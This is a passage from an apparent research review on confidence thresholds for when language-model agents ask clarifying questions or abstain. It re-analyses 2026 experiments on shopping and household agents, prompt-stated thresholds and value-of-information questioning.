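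A cut-off can fail even on the same questions if the prompt changes. With a prompt to reason step by step, Qwen3-4B had an error rate of 20.3% under the old cut-off, twice the limit. Recalibrating with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the share of questions the model answered fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. A prompt in more formal language needed no new cut-off.

Recalibration needs a minimum number of labelled examples. A model with a true error rate of 10% would get 25 questions in a row right about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵), so even a perfect record on 25 examples can't show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. It takes at least 29. In the move from MMLU-Pro to ARC, the share of questions that Llama answered rose with the number of new examples:

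| New labelled examples | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |

Salem and colleagues got worse results when they combined the 500 new examples with the old ones from MMLU-Pro. Llama then answered only 41.7% of the questions.

Designers can also leave the cut-off alone and correct the confidence score, but that correction may not transfer either. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a correction that used token probabilities. When applied to different mathematics data from the data it was fitted on, the correction made the scores less accurate.

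### Detecting missing information in new settings

Few transfer tests concern clarification. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate the probability that a question was unanswerable from a model's internal activity. Some of their questions were mathematics problems with a missing quantity, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some had no known answer.

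The researchers trained a probe on some kinds of question and tested it on another, using a cut-off of 0.5. Half the questions in each dataset were unanswerable, but with two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Granite-4.1-8B, the probe flagged 94–99% of the mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD questions as unanswerable. Within individual datasets, its scores still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones more often than chance in seven of eight cases, so much of its ability to tell them apart carried over even though the cut-off didn't.

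No other single cut-off fixed this. The next table shows how often each model either declined an unanswerable question or correctly answered an answerable one.

| Model | Cut-off 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | Instruction to decline, no probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.5% | 58.2% | 58.9% | 60.0% | 60.3% | 63.6% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 54.8% | 54.9% | 52.6% | 49.2% | 44.1% | 61.1% |

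The best cut-off was high for Qwen and low for Granite. A one-line instruction to decline unanswerable questions outperformed the probe at every setting.

Kamiński and colleagues also tested conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece and answered clarifying questions. Probes trained on single questions transferred badly to this format. In 74–98% of conversations, they indicated too early, usually by one or two turns, that the model had enough information, so an agent that relied on them would have stopped asking too soon.

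Retraining the probes on conversations helped. At a cut-off of 0.5, 74–88% of the questions they triggered came when something was still missing, compared with 54–58% of questions asked at random times. The probes detected 68–90% of the incomplete turns. A classifier given only the text of the user's messages separated complete from incomplete turns about as well, so the probes may have learned little beyond the wording.

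Tuning the cut-off can't fix every error, as one conversation about a bake sale shows. The user had baked 6 trays of 12 muffins, planned to give away a quarter and sell the rest for $2 each, and wanted to know how much the sale would raise. The probe gave a probability of 0.35 that something was missing before the user mentioned the donation, and 0.40 afterwards, when nothing was missing. At the cut-off of 0.5, Qwen didn't ask and wrongly answered $144, which it corrected to $108 after the user mentioned the donation. A cut-off low enough to flag the missing detail would also have flagged the complete request.

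Better timing didn't reliably improve the final answers. Compared with no intervention, the retrained probes significantly raised success for two of the four models, but lowered it for Qwen from 76.4% to 69.3%. Even with perfect knowledge of when information was missing, Qwen succeeded only 72.1% of the time, so how it used the clarifications mattered more than the threshold.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) tested a model trained to decide when to ask for clarification without using a threshold. On two sets of general-knowledge questions unlike its training data, it asked in 5.6% and 9.4% of cases, far less often than on ambiguous questions like those it was trained on. This suggests that it doesn't ask indiscriminately, but the low rate alone can't show whether it failed to ask when a question needed clarifying.

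### Agents and long tasks

An agent can also face unfamiliar situations from one step to the next within a single task. Lin and colleagues' survey of agent uncertainty includes an experiment with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a task. An agent with one confidence cut-off for the whole task could therefore ask too rarely in the later steps, even if the cut-off looked right on average.

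Good calibration at each step doesn't determine how often whole tasks succeed, either. Suppose an agent takes two steps, gets each right 90% of the time, and has perfectly calibrated confidence at both. It completes 90% of tasks if its mistakes at the two steps always occur in the same attempts, but only 80% if they never do.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether finished runs succeeded on three sets of agent tasks, where average success rates ranged from 39% to 73%. One baseline, based on token probabilities from a substitute model, looked well calibrated but distinguished successes from failures little better than chance. The paper's method breaks the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, has a model rate each one against the record of the run, and multiplies the ratings. It had the lowest calibration error on all three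 sets without using any labelled examples. But it needs a completed run, so an agent can't use it to decide whether to ask before acting.

These two experiments concern an agent's chance of success, which can be low even when the request is complete. Matsnev tested a threshold for uncertainty about the request itself, using shopping and household agents, and found that no single threshold value (θ) was best for every model and benchmark.

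## One threshold across five models: shopping and household agents in 2026

Matsnev ran the same trigger at three thresholds on five models and two kinds of task, a fairly direct test of whether one threshold suits different agents. The design follows Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci's proposal in *Position* (2025) that an agent should ask about an ambiguous request as well as report a number for its uncertainty.

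At every step of a task, the model writes one response containing:

1. its reasoning
2. a request uncertainty *u* from 0 to 1, with an explanation
3. its next action
4. its confidence that this action will make progress, with an explanation.

If *u* ≥ θ, the agent asks for clarification. Otherwise, it carries out the action. Both scores and both explanations stay in the history that the model reads at later steps. Matsnev used θ = 0.5 by default.

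A *u* of 0 means the request is complete, 0.5 means at least one detail is open, and 1 means critical details are missing. The prompt also asks the model to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option, which should prevent some useless questions.

### Tasks with details removed

The shopping tasks come from WebShop, a simulated online store, and the household tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation in which an agent might have to put a clean mug on a desk. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in each. A stripped shopping request keeps the product type and the price limit but loses words such as "black" or "leather". A stripped household request loses either the object or the place, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asks about a stripped task, it receives the full instruction.

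Matsnev compared the method with two simpler ones. In ReAct+UE, the model reasons, acts and states a single confidence at each step. Uncertainty-Aware Memory (UAM), from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), also keeps past confidences and explanations in the history. Neither has a threshold, but both prompt the model to ask for clarification if the goal is ambiguous or lacks key details.

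The table averages the results over the five models. Accuracy is the share of tasks on which the agent correctly decided whether to ask. The last row shows the results an agent would get by asking about every task.

| Method | Shopping F1 | Shopping accuracy | Household F1 | Household accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct+UE | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| UAM | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Matsnev's method, θ = 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
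| Always ask | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Matsnev's method had the highest F1 for all five models on shopping tasks and for four of the five on household tasks. On household tasks, its average F1 was 73% higher than ReAct+UE's and 36% higher than UAM's. Its decisions about when to ask were also correct considerably more often than those of an agent that always asks.

On the shopping tasks, the two simpler methods were much less accurate than a coin toss, which would score about 0.50. The published rates for DeepSeek-v3.2-exp with UAM imply that it asked for clarification on 43 of the 50 complete requests but only 9 of the 50 stripped ones. One possible reason is that a detailed request is harder to match to a product than one like "a shirt under $50", which is easy to satisfy with the first shirt in the list. An agent that can't find a match may ask the user for help. If so, the shopping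 scores partly measure how often agents get stuck.

The way Matsnev counts questions may add to this. A run counts as asking if the agent asks at any step, so longer runs have more chances to trigger a question. If each step of a complete request had an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold, a 15-step run would contain a needless question 54% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

Matsnev's prompt also differs from those of the simpler methods in two ways. It adds a separate score for the request, and it tells the model to be meticulous and describes at length what an incomplete request looks like. The other prompts cover the subject in one sentence. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra instructions. Matsnev could have tested this by giving ReAct+UE the same instructions without the separate score.

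### Moving the threshold

Matsnev then repeated the tests with θ at 0.25 and 0.75. Bold marks the best F1 in each row.

| Model | F1, θ = 0.25 | F1, θ = 0.5 | F1, θ = 0.75 | Recall, θ = 0.25 | Recall, θ = 0.5 | Recall, θ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shopping** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | **0.188** | 0.151 | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.542 | **0.614** | 0.192 | 0.580 | 0.700 | 0.140 |
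| GLM-4.7 | 0.575 | **0.756** | 0.515 | 0.639 | 0.829 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | **0.633** | 0.505 | 0.396 | 0.633 | 0.511 | 0.404 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | **0.385** | 0.250 | 0.237 | 0.447 | 0.255 | 0.224 |
| **Household** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.1 | **0.735** | 0.638 | 0.071 | 0.621 | 0.484 | 0.037 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.707 | 0.722 | **0.878** | 0.976 | 0.929 | 0.977 |
| GLM-4.7 | **0.681** | 0.667 | 0.457 | 0.640 | 0.609 | 0.296 |
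| Qwen3.5-35B | **0.698** | 0.639 | 0.500 | 0.815 | 0.742 | 0.462 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | **0.733** | 0.722 | 0.588 | 0.917 | 0.729 | 0.500 |

The lowest threshold is best in seven of the ten rows, 0.5 in two and 0.75 in one. The sharpest contrast is between GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek on household tasks. Raising θ from 0.25 to 0.75 nearly stopped GPT-5.1 from asking and cut its recall from 0.621 to 0.037. The same change raised DeepSeek's F1 from 0.707 to 0.878. DeepSeek still asked about nearly every stripped task, but its published rates imply that it asked about only 11 of 45 complete ones, down from 33.

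The wording of the scale may explain why the two models reacted so differently. Matsnev removed one detail from each stripped household task, and the prompt assigns a score of 0.5 when at least one choice is open. A model that applied this literally would score "put a mug somewhere" at 0.5 and ask at θ = 0.5 but not at 0.75. A model that treated the destination as a critical detail would score the same request at 1 and ask at every threshold. Both readings are reasonable, but a threshold of 0.75 works only with the second.

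The scale also makes the two lower thresholds nearly equivalent. If a model used only the scores 0, 0.5 and 1, the agent would ask about the same requests at θ = 0.25 as at θ = 0.5. Any difference between those columns must come from other scores, random variation or the change in the prompt.

### How much tuning gains

A designer who used 0.25 for everything would have lost little by F1:

| Choice of θ | Mean F1, shopping | Mean F1, household |
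|---|---|---|
| 0.25 for every model | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 for every model | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 for every model | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Best value for each model and benchmark | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Even the last row overstates the benefit of tuning, because the thresholds were chosen on the same tasks used to measure F1. Some of them scored best by luck, and their advantage would shrink on new tasks. So on average, avoiding a bad value such as 0.75 mattered more than finding the best one for each model.

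However, the average does not show large differences for individual users. With DeepSeek on household tasks, the agent asks a needless question on about three-quarters of complete requests at the global threshold of 0.25, compared with a quarter at 0.75. F1 gives needless questions little weight on these benchmarks. On shopping, only one of the 15 combinations of model and threshold beat the F1 of 0.667 that an agent gets by always asking.

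The best threshold also depends on the measure. By the share of tasks completed, 0.5 is best in six of the ten rows, and 0.25 and 0.75 are each best in two. DeepSeek completed 13.8% of the household tasks at 0.25 and 34.8% at 0.75, perhaps because needless questions used up its steps at the lower threshold. Neither measure includes a penalty for each question, although the value-of-information experiments of the same year did.

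### Small samples and rising recall

Matsnev planned 100 tasks for each combination and ran each task once, but many of the published rates fit fewer tasks. GLM-4.7's household results, for example, match 50, 45 and 54 tasks at the three thresholds. GPT-5.1's recall of 0.037 at θ = 0.75 fits one question on 27 stripped tasks. The reported precision is 0.989, although precision calculated from a single question can only be 0 or 1.

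With about 45 stripped tasks, a recall near 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly ±14 percentage points. The drops in GPT-5.1's recall and DeepSeek's needless questions are both far too large to be chance. But 0.25 won several of its seven rows by tiny margins. If GLM-4.7 had asked about one more stripped household task at θ = 0.5, 0.5 would have won that row. The count of seven, two and one is therefore much less certain than the finding that GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek need different thresholds on household tasks.

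Recall also rises with θ in three places, most clearly for GLM-4.7 on shopping, from 0.639 to 0.829. This couldn't happen if the scores stayed the same, because raising the threshold would only remove questions. The rise could be due to random variation between runs or differences in which tasks entered the results.

Another possible cause is that the prompt gives the model the threshold before it writes the score. Matsnev's pseudocode compares *u* with θ after the model has responded, but the prompt also contains the rule that the model must ask when *u* reaches θ, with the value of θ filled in. The model may therefore score a request differently when the threshold is 0.5 than when it is 0.25. It can also ask when its score is below the threshold, because asking is one of its ordinary actions.

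### Writing a threshold into the prompt

Other experiments show that models can respond unpredictably to a threshold in their prompt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this on factual questions with 12 versions of four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave the scores as 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. A model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*, so it should abstain more as *t* rises.

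Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points. The wording of the prompt had a far larger effect. At *t* = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, abstention was almost the same at every threshold.

Moon also found a counterpart to Matsnev's rising recall. On 13.5% of questions on average, and 40% for one version, a model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a higher one. A model that followed the rule and had a fixed level of confidence in its answer could not do this. These were small models deciding whether to answer, not agents deciding whether to ask, but their instruction has the same form as Matsnev's.

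Larger models do better. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to abstain on multiple-choice questions whenever its confidence was below *T*%. It abstained more as *T* rose, but it also abstained when its confidence was above the threshold. With 80% confidence and a threshold of about 46%, it abstained about half the time, when it should always have answered.

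The same prompt hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had to tune the wording before they could study the threshold, so they had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

Their results also support the idea that a threshold in the prompt can change the score. They measured GPT-4o's confidence twice, first without an option to abstain and then under the instruction. The first measurement and the threshold both helped predict whether it would abstain. The threshold added little to the predictions when they used the second measurement instead, which suggests that the second measurement already reflected the threshold. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that rewording a request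 for confidence without changing its meaning can also shift the score for the same answer enough to change a decision based on a threshold.

A designer can avoid part of this problem by leaving θ out of the prompt and comparing the model's confidence score with it in code. Moon did this with P(True), corrected using labelled answers. The models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, so the threshold controlled how often they answered. The results still depended on the labelled answers used for the correction. When it was fitted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, another set of factual questions, the 0.75 threshold scored worse than abstaining on everything.

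This change would also reduce the number of runs needed to tune Matsnev's agents. A designer could run each task once without letting the agent ask, record *u* at every step, and work out afterwards where each θ would have triggered a question. Recall could then only fall or stay the same as θ rose. Measuring the effect on task success would still take separate runs, because the user's answer changes what the agent does next.

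### Overconfidence in the action

Matsnev's trigger uses only the score for the request. The method uses the confidence in the action to predict whether a run will fail, and that confidence was far too high. For GPT-5.1, the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate) ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across the methods and benchmarks. With Matsnev's method, GPT-OSS-120B completed only 6.9% of the original WebShop tasks and had a calibration error of 0.825, so its stated confidence must have averaged about 0.89. An agent that asked only when this confidence fell below 0.8 would rarely have asked.

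Matsnev suggests that a model tends to justify an action it has already chosen. The confidence still had some use for ranking runs on the original WebShop tasks, where GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step separated successful runs from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the method.

Combining confidences over a whole run can make them look more informative than they are. On the original household tasks, multiplying GPT-5.1's stated confidences gave an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Matsnev replaced them with random numbers, one for each step, and still got 0.92 to 0.94. Failed runs were longer, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product. A threshold on that product would work mostly as a limit on the number of steps. Lin and colleagues similarly found that stated confidence did not consistently beat the step number.

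### Does reporting uncertainty make agents worse?

Averaged over the five models and five sets of tasks, the success rate fell from 28.6% with ReAct+UE to 27.8% with UAM and 27.0% with Matsnev's method. Matsnev calls this drop *capability dilution*. In runs where Matsnev's method failed and ReAct+UE succeeded, the model often wrote at length about whether the request was complete and gave only a cursory reason for its action. Matsnev thinks the model has a limited amount of reasoning to divide between the task and reporting its own uncertainty.

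The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Each average covers at most 2,500 tasks, and a gap of 1.6 percentage points could easily be chance. Matsnev also says that the loss is largest on demanding tasks, shopping and a set of simulated websites called REAL, and absent on the household tasks. That is true of GPT-5.1, but the averages over all five models show a different pattern:

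| Tasks | ReAct+UE | UAM | Matsnev's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, original | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Shopping, half stripped | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| Household, original | 61% | 56% | 56% |
| Household, half stripped | 41% | 41% | 37% |
| Simulated websites | 11% | 15% | 13% |

Success fell mostly on the household tasks and rose slightly on the simulated websites. On the stripped household set, the whole decline came from DeepSeek, whose success rate fell from 54.0% with ReAct+UE to 22.9% with Matsnev's method. At θ = 0.5, that method had DeepSeek asking about roughly two-thirds of the complete tasks. A badly placed threshold may have harmed DeepSeek's results more than the extra writing did.

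### Moving the estimate into the model

Matsnev concludes that prompting can show that the two kinds of uncertainty are worth separating, but that developers should train models to estimate them. A trained model would distinguish a hard task from an incomplete request without a long prompt, track its uncertainty over a whole run, and explain in words what is unclear. It might not need to reason about a separate report, and it would learn when to ask instead of using a numerical threshold.

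Moon's training experiments suggest that it is hard to teach a model to follow different thresholds. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to the threshold in its prompt, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 17% of questions at 0.3, which it had not seen in training, and 31% at 0.5, although it should have answered more often at the lower threshold.

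Training on four thresholds corrected the order, so that the answer rate fell as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. The original two-threshold training also worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher than constant abstention at the unseen threshold of 0.75. But with either version of the training, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question made OLMo answer about 93% of the time at 0.75.

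## One threshold under different costs: the 2026 value-of-information experiments

Neither of Matsnev's measures included a cost for asking questions. Dong and colleagues included one and also varied how much a right answer was worth. They conclude that a designer has to pick the confidence threshold by hand for each combination of task and cost. Their alternative is an agent that estimates the value of information of each possible question and asks only if that value exceeds the cost. The paper came out in January 2026 and was published in July in the proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. In the published abstract, they still say that the method needs no tuning.

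### Three tasks with a price on each question

In the guessing game, the agent asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal or a patient's disease. Guessing the animal correctly earns 1 point, and a correct diagnosis earns 10. There are 100 candidate animals and 15 candidate diseases, according to *Dong, Hu, Hui, Zhang, Vulić, Bobu & Collier (2026)*, a web page that restates the paper's model in formal definitions.

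In the flight task, the agent sees which flights a user picked in earlier rounds and has to choose among three new ones, but it can first ask about a preference. The shopping task uses WebShop, the simulated store from Matsnev's tests. In all three tasks, the final score is the reward minus *c* for each question asked, where *c* is 0.01 or 0.05.

Dong and colleagues compared their method with four simpler ones:

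- never asking
- asking a fixed number of questions
- a prompt that leaves it to the model to decide when to stop asking
- asking until the model's confidence reaches 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9.

All the experiments used GPT-4.1 (labeled "GPT-4" in the tables) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026.

### Computing the value of a question

The calculation starts from a belief *b*, which gives each thing θ that the user might mean a probability *b*(θ). If *U*(θ, *a*) is the utility of action *a* when the user means θ, the best the agent can expect from acting now is

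*V*(*b*) = maxₐ Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*).

A question *q* has several possible answers *o*, and each would change the belief to some *b*ₒ. The value of the question is the average of *V* over those answers, minus *V* now:

VoI(*q*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *q*) *V*(*b*ₒ) − *V*(*b*).

The agent repeats these steps:

1. The model estimates the probability of each candidate.
2. It writes several possible questions, five in the guessing game.
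3. It predicts how the user would answer each question if each candidate were the right one.
4. The program computes the VoI of every question.
5. If the highest VoI exceeds *c*, the agent asks that question and updates its belief. Otherwise, it acts.

Suppose only two animals are left, an alpaca with probability 0.7 and a llama with 0.3, and the question is "Is it kept mainly for its fleece?" People thinking of an alpaca would say yes 80% of the time, and people thinking of a llama 40% of the time.

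| | Answer is yes | Answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Llama | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The agent should guess alpaca after a yes and llama after a no. It would be right with probability 0.56 + 0.18 = 0.74, up from 0.70, so the question is worth 0.04 points. That is less than *c* = 0.05, so the agent should guess without asking. If the two candidates were diseases with the same probabilities, the question would be worth 0.4 points, and the agent should ask, although its confidence would still be 0.7.

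If the yes rates were 60% and 40%, the answer would move the agent's confidence to 0.78 or 0.61, but alpaca would still be the best guess either way, so the question would be worth nothing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that the value before costs can't be negative for an agent with an accurate belief, essentially because such an agent can always ignore the answer. The value can be at most the expected regret of acting now, which is 0.30 for the alpaca. *Act or Clarify?* points out that this is the value of an answer that removes all doubt.

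Users can also give the agent permission when they answer a question. *Proactive Service Agents* therefore lists a change in what the agent may do, as well as a change in what it believes, among the reasons a question can be worthwhile. For example, an agent may know exactly which ticket the user wants and still need to ask before paying for it.

### One threshold for two games

The published scores for the guessing game fit a simple formula:

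score = 10*A* + 10*D* − *c*(10*m* + *n*),

where *A* and *D* are the shares of animals and diagnoses that the agent gets right, and *m* and *n* are the average numbers of questions per animal and per diagnosis. This is the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.

An agent with a confidence threshold doesn't use *c* in its decisions, so it behaves the same whatever the cost. The formula can therefore give its score at costs that Dong and colleagues didn't try with GPT-4.1. The last two columns of the table were calculated this way, and bold marks the best score in each column.

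| Threshold | Animals right | Questions per animal | Diagnoses right | Questions per diagnosis | *c* = 0.01 | *c* = 0.05 | *c* = 0.10 | *c* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 1% | 0 | 6% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | **0.70** |
| 0.5 | 20% | 4.01 | 31% | 2.54 | 4.67 | 2.97 | 0.84 | −3.43 |
| 0.7 | 45% | 5.68 | 60% | 4.56 | 9.89 | 7.43 | **4.36** | −1.77 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 8.48 | 65% | 6.49 | **11.49** | **7.84** | 3.27 | −5.86 |

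Going from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 1.9 points of reward and about 30 questions over the eleven games, so it pays only while a question costs less than 1.9/29.93, or about 0.063. The same calculation for each game on its own gives very different ranges:

| | 0.9 is best | 0.7 is best | Never asking is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for both games | Up to 0.063 | 0.063–0.16 | Above 0.16 |
| Animals only | Up to 0.05 | 0.05–0.077 | Above 0.077 |
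| Diagnoses only | Up to 0.26 | 0.26–1.18 | Above 1.18 |

At *c* = 0.10, the best shared threshold scores 4.36. An agent that never asked about animals and used a threshold of 0.9 for diagnoses would score 0.10 + 5.85 = 5.95. Using one threshold for both games therefore loses about 1.6 points. Finer tuning between 0.7 and 0.9 is unlikely to recover much of that, because the two games need opposite changes to the threshold.

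That supports the paper's argument, but only at costs above the two it used in its main experiments. At 0.01, a threshold of 0.9 is the best of the three for both games, and at 0.05 it is still best for diagnoses and ties with 0.7 for animals. At those two costs, a designer using GPT-4.1 for this game could have kept the threshold at 0.9. The best threshold for diagnoses may also be higher than any the paper tested. If one question settled the diagnosis, the simple cost formula would put the cut-off at 0.995 for *c* = 0.05. The crossing points are also approximate, since an accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points if the agent played each of the 100 animals once.

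Dong and colleagues illustrate the effect of stakes with one animal and one patient, at *c* = 0.05:

| | Threshold of 0.9 | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 17 questions, alpaca (right) | 8 questions, alpaca (right) |
| Score | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Patient | 9 questions, irritable bowel syndrome (wrong) | 13 questions, constipation (right) |
| Score | −0.45 | 9.35 |

The threshold agent was only 55% confident in "alpaca" after eight questions, so it kept asking long after further questions had stopped being worthwhile. With the patient, it reached 90% confidence and stopped asking too soon.

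These examples don't match GPT-4.1's averages. At *c* = 0.05, its value-of-information agent asked an average of 11.5 questions per animal and 8.0 per diagnosis, while the agent with a threshold of 0.9 asked 8.5 and 6.5. *Dong, Hu, Hui, Zhang, Vulić, Bobu & Collier (2026)* repeat the claim that the method asks more about diseases than about animals because the stakes are higher, but with GPT-4.1 it asked more about animals on average. Telling 100 animals apart takes more questions than telling 15 diseases apart. To isolate the effect of stakes, Dong and colleagues would have had to keep the game fixed and change only the reward.

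### Results against tuned baselines

The next table compares the value-of-information agent with the best result from any of the three thresholds and from any of the other baselines. Picking the best results after seeing the scores favours the baselines.

| Task and model | *c* | Best threshold | Best other baseline | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guessing** | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 11.49 (0.9) | 14.40 (20 questions) | 14.14 |
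| GPT-4.1 | 0.05 | 7.84 (0.9) | 8.30 (10 questions) | 9.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.01 | 5.38 (0.9) | 5.96 (prompt) | 7.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.05 | 2.21 (0.5) | 3.79 (prompt) | 4.05 |
| **Flights** | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 0.22 (0.7) | 0.32 (3 or 4 questions) | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.05 | 0.17 (0.7) | 0.22 (2 questions) | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.24 (0.9) | 0.22 (prompt) | 0.28 |
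| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.05 | 0.17 (0.9) | 0.21 (prompt) | 0.23 |
| **Shopping** | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.01 | 0.60 (0.9) | 0.59 (3 or 4 questions) | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.05 | 0.53 (0.7) | 0.54 (never ask) | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.56 (0.9) | 0.57 (4 questions) | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.05 | 0.51 (0.7) | 0.50 (never ask) | 0.50 |

The new method beats every baseline in seven of the twelve rows, ties in two and loses in three, two of them by very small margins. In the third loss, GPT-4.1 does better by always asking 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis, because each question costs only 0.01. The best threshold is 0.9 in seven rows, 0.7 in four and 0.5 in one, and it changes with the cost in three of the six task-model pairs.

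The method comes close to the best tuned baseline without being tuned for each row, which is useful even where it doesn't beat it. On shopping, avoiding this tuning is its only advantage. With GPT-4.1 at *c* = 0.01, it had the same average score and the same average number of questions as a threshold of 0.9.

Dong and colleagues also tried five costs on the guessing game with Gemini, and tuned the baselines over nine settings:

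| *c* | Best baseline | Its score | Value of information | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Threshold of 0.9 | 8.30 | 8.64 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | Threshold of 0.9 | 6.88 | 7.72 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5 questions | 3.65 | 5.01 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | Threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0.00 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The abstract reports a gain of up to 1.36 points "in high-cost settings", but that figure comes from the middle row, and the method lost at the two highest costs.

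The score below zero in the last row is odd. If an agent's estimates are accurate and it asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost, it should do at least as well, on average, as one that never asks. Barring bad luck, Gemini overestimated how much the answers would help.

These scores also disagree with those in the paper's appendix for the same game, model and costs (0.01 and 0.05). At a cost of 0.05, the value-of-information agent scores 4.05 in the appendix instead of 5.01, the five-question baseline scores 1.75 instead of 3.65, and never asking scores 0.70 instead of 0. The best baseline there is the prompt, at 3.79, so the agent's gain over the best baseline shrinks from 1.36 to 0.26. The scoring formula seems to be the same in both places, since the five-question scores fall by exactly 55*c* in each. I think the numbers come from separate runs. If so, two runs of the same baseline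 can differ by more than the 1.36 gain.

### Better questions or better timing?

Besides using a different stopping rule, the value-of-information agent generates five questions and asks the most valuable one, while the threshold agent asks whatever question the model generates. The value-of-information agent also bases its final answer on an explicit list of probabilities.

With Gemini, these differences probably mattered more than the timing. The threshold agents got 27–31% of diagnoses right, and agents that always asked five or ten questions got 29–30%, so asking more ordinary questions evidently didn't help. The value-of-information agent got 55% right with an average of 7.6 questions, and a better stopping rule alone could hardly have produced that.

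With GPT-4.1 at *c* = 0.05, the new method scored 1.67 points in the ten-animal game and a threshold of 0.9 scored 1.66. In the diagnosis game, the new method scored 7.40, the threshold 6.18, and always asking ten questions 7.30. A designer who used the threshold for animals and ten questions for diagnoses would have scored 8.96 in total, against 9.07 for the new method. Most of the new method's lead over the shared baselines therefore disappears when the designer can choose a baseline for each game.

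The confidence score also changed between tasks. In the guessing game, the model outputs a number from 1 to 100 on a labeled scale, where anything above 80 means "very strong evidence". In the flight task, the program derives the confidence from token probabilities. A threshold of 0.7 therefore applies to a different score in each task, and the need for a new threshold may come as much from the change of score as from the change of task.

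GPT-4.1's token probabilities seem to have been a poor guide on flights. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent asked 2.8 questions on average and earned a reward of 0.24 before costs, while asking three questions every time earned 0.35.

Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *LAVOIR*, separate the choice of question from the timing more cleanly. Their model routes customers' messages to the right department. In one pass, it outputs a probability for each department and an estimate of how much each possible question would raise the probability of the right decision. They tested several policies on top of the same model, with at most two questions per conversation:

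| When it asks | What it asks about | Familiar routing tasks | New routing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.611 | 0.492 |
| Top probability is below a cut-off | A random missing detail | 0.763 | 0.574 |
| More than one department is still likely | The most valuable detail | 0.791 | 0.595 |
| The best question's value exceeds *c* | The most valuable detail | 0.799 | 0.616 |

The scores are accuracies averaged over question budgets from zero to two, so they don't depend on one choice of cut-off. On familiar tasks, choosing the question well accounts for most of the gain over the simple threshold, and the value-based trigger adds only 0.008. On new tasks, the two contribute equally. The trigger also mattered more when Yılmaz and colleagues calibrated the probabilities more crudely. Every mistake counted the same in this experiment, so it didn't test the case where a value-based trigger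 should help most, when some mistakes are worse than others.

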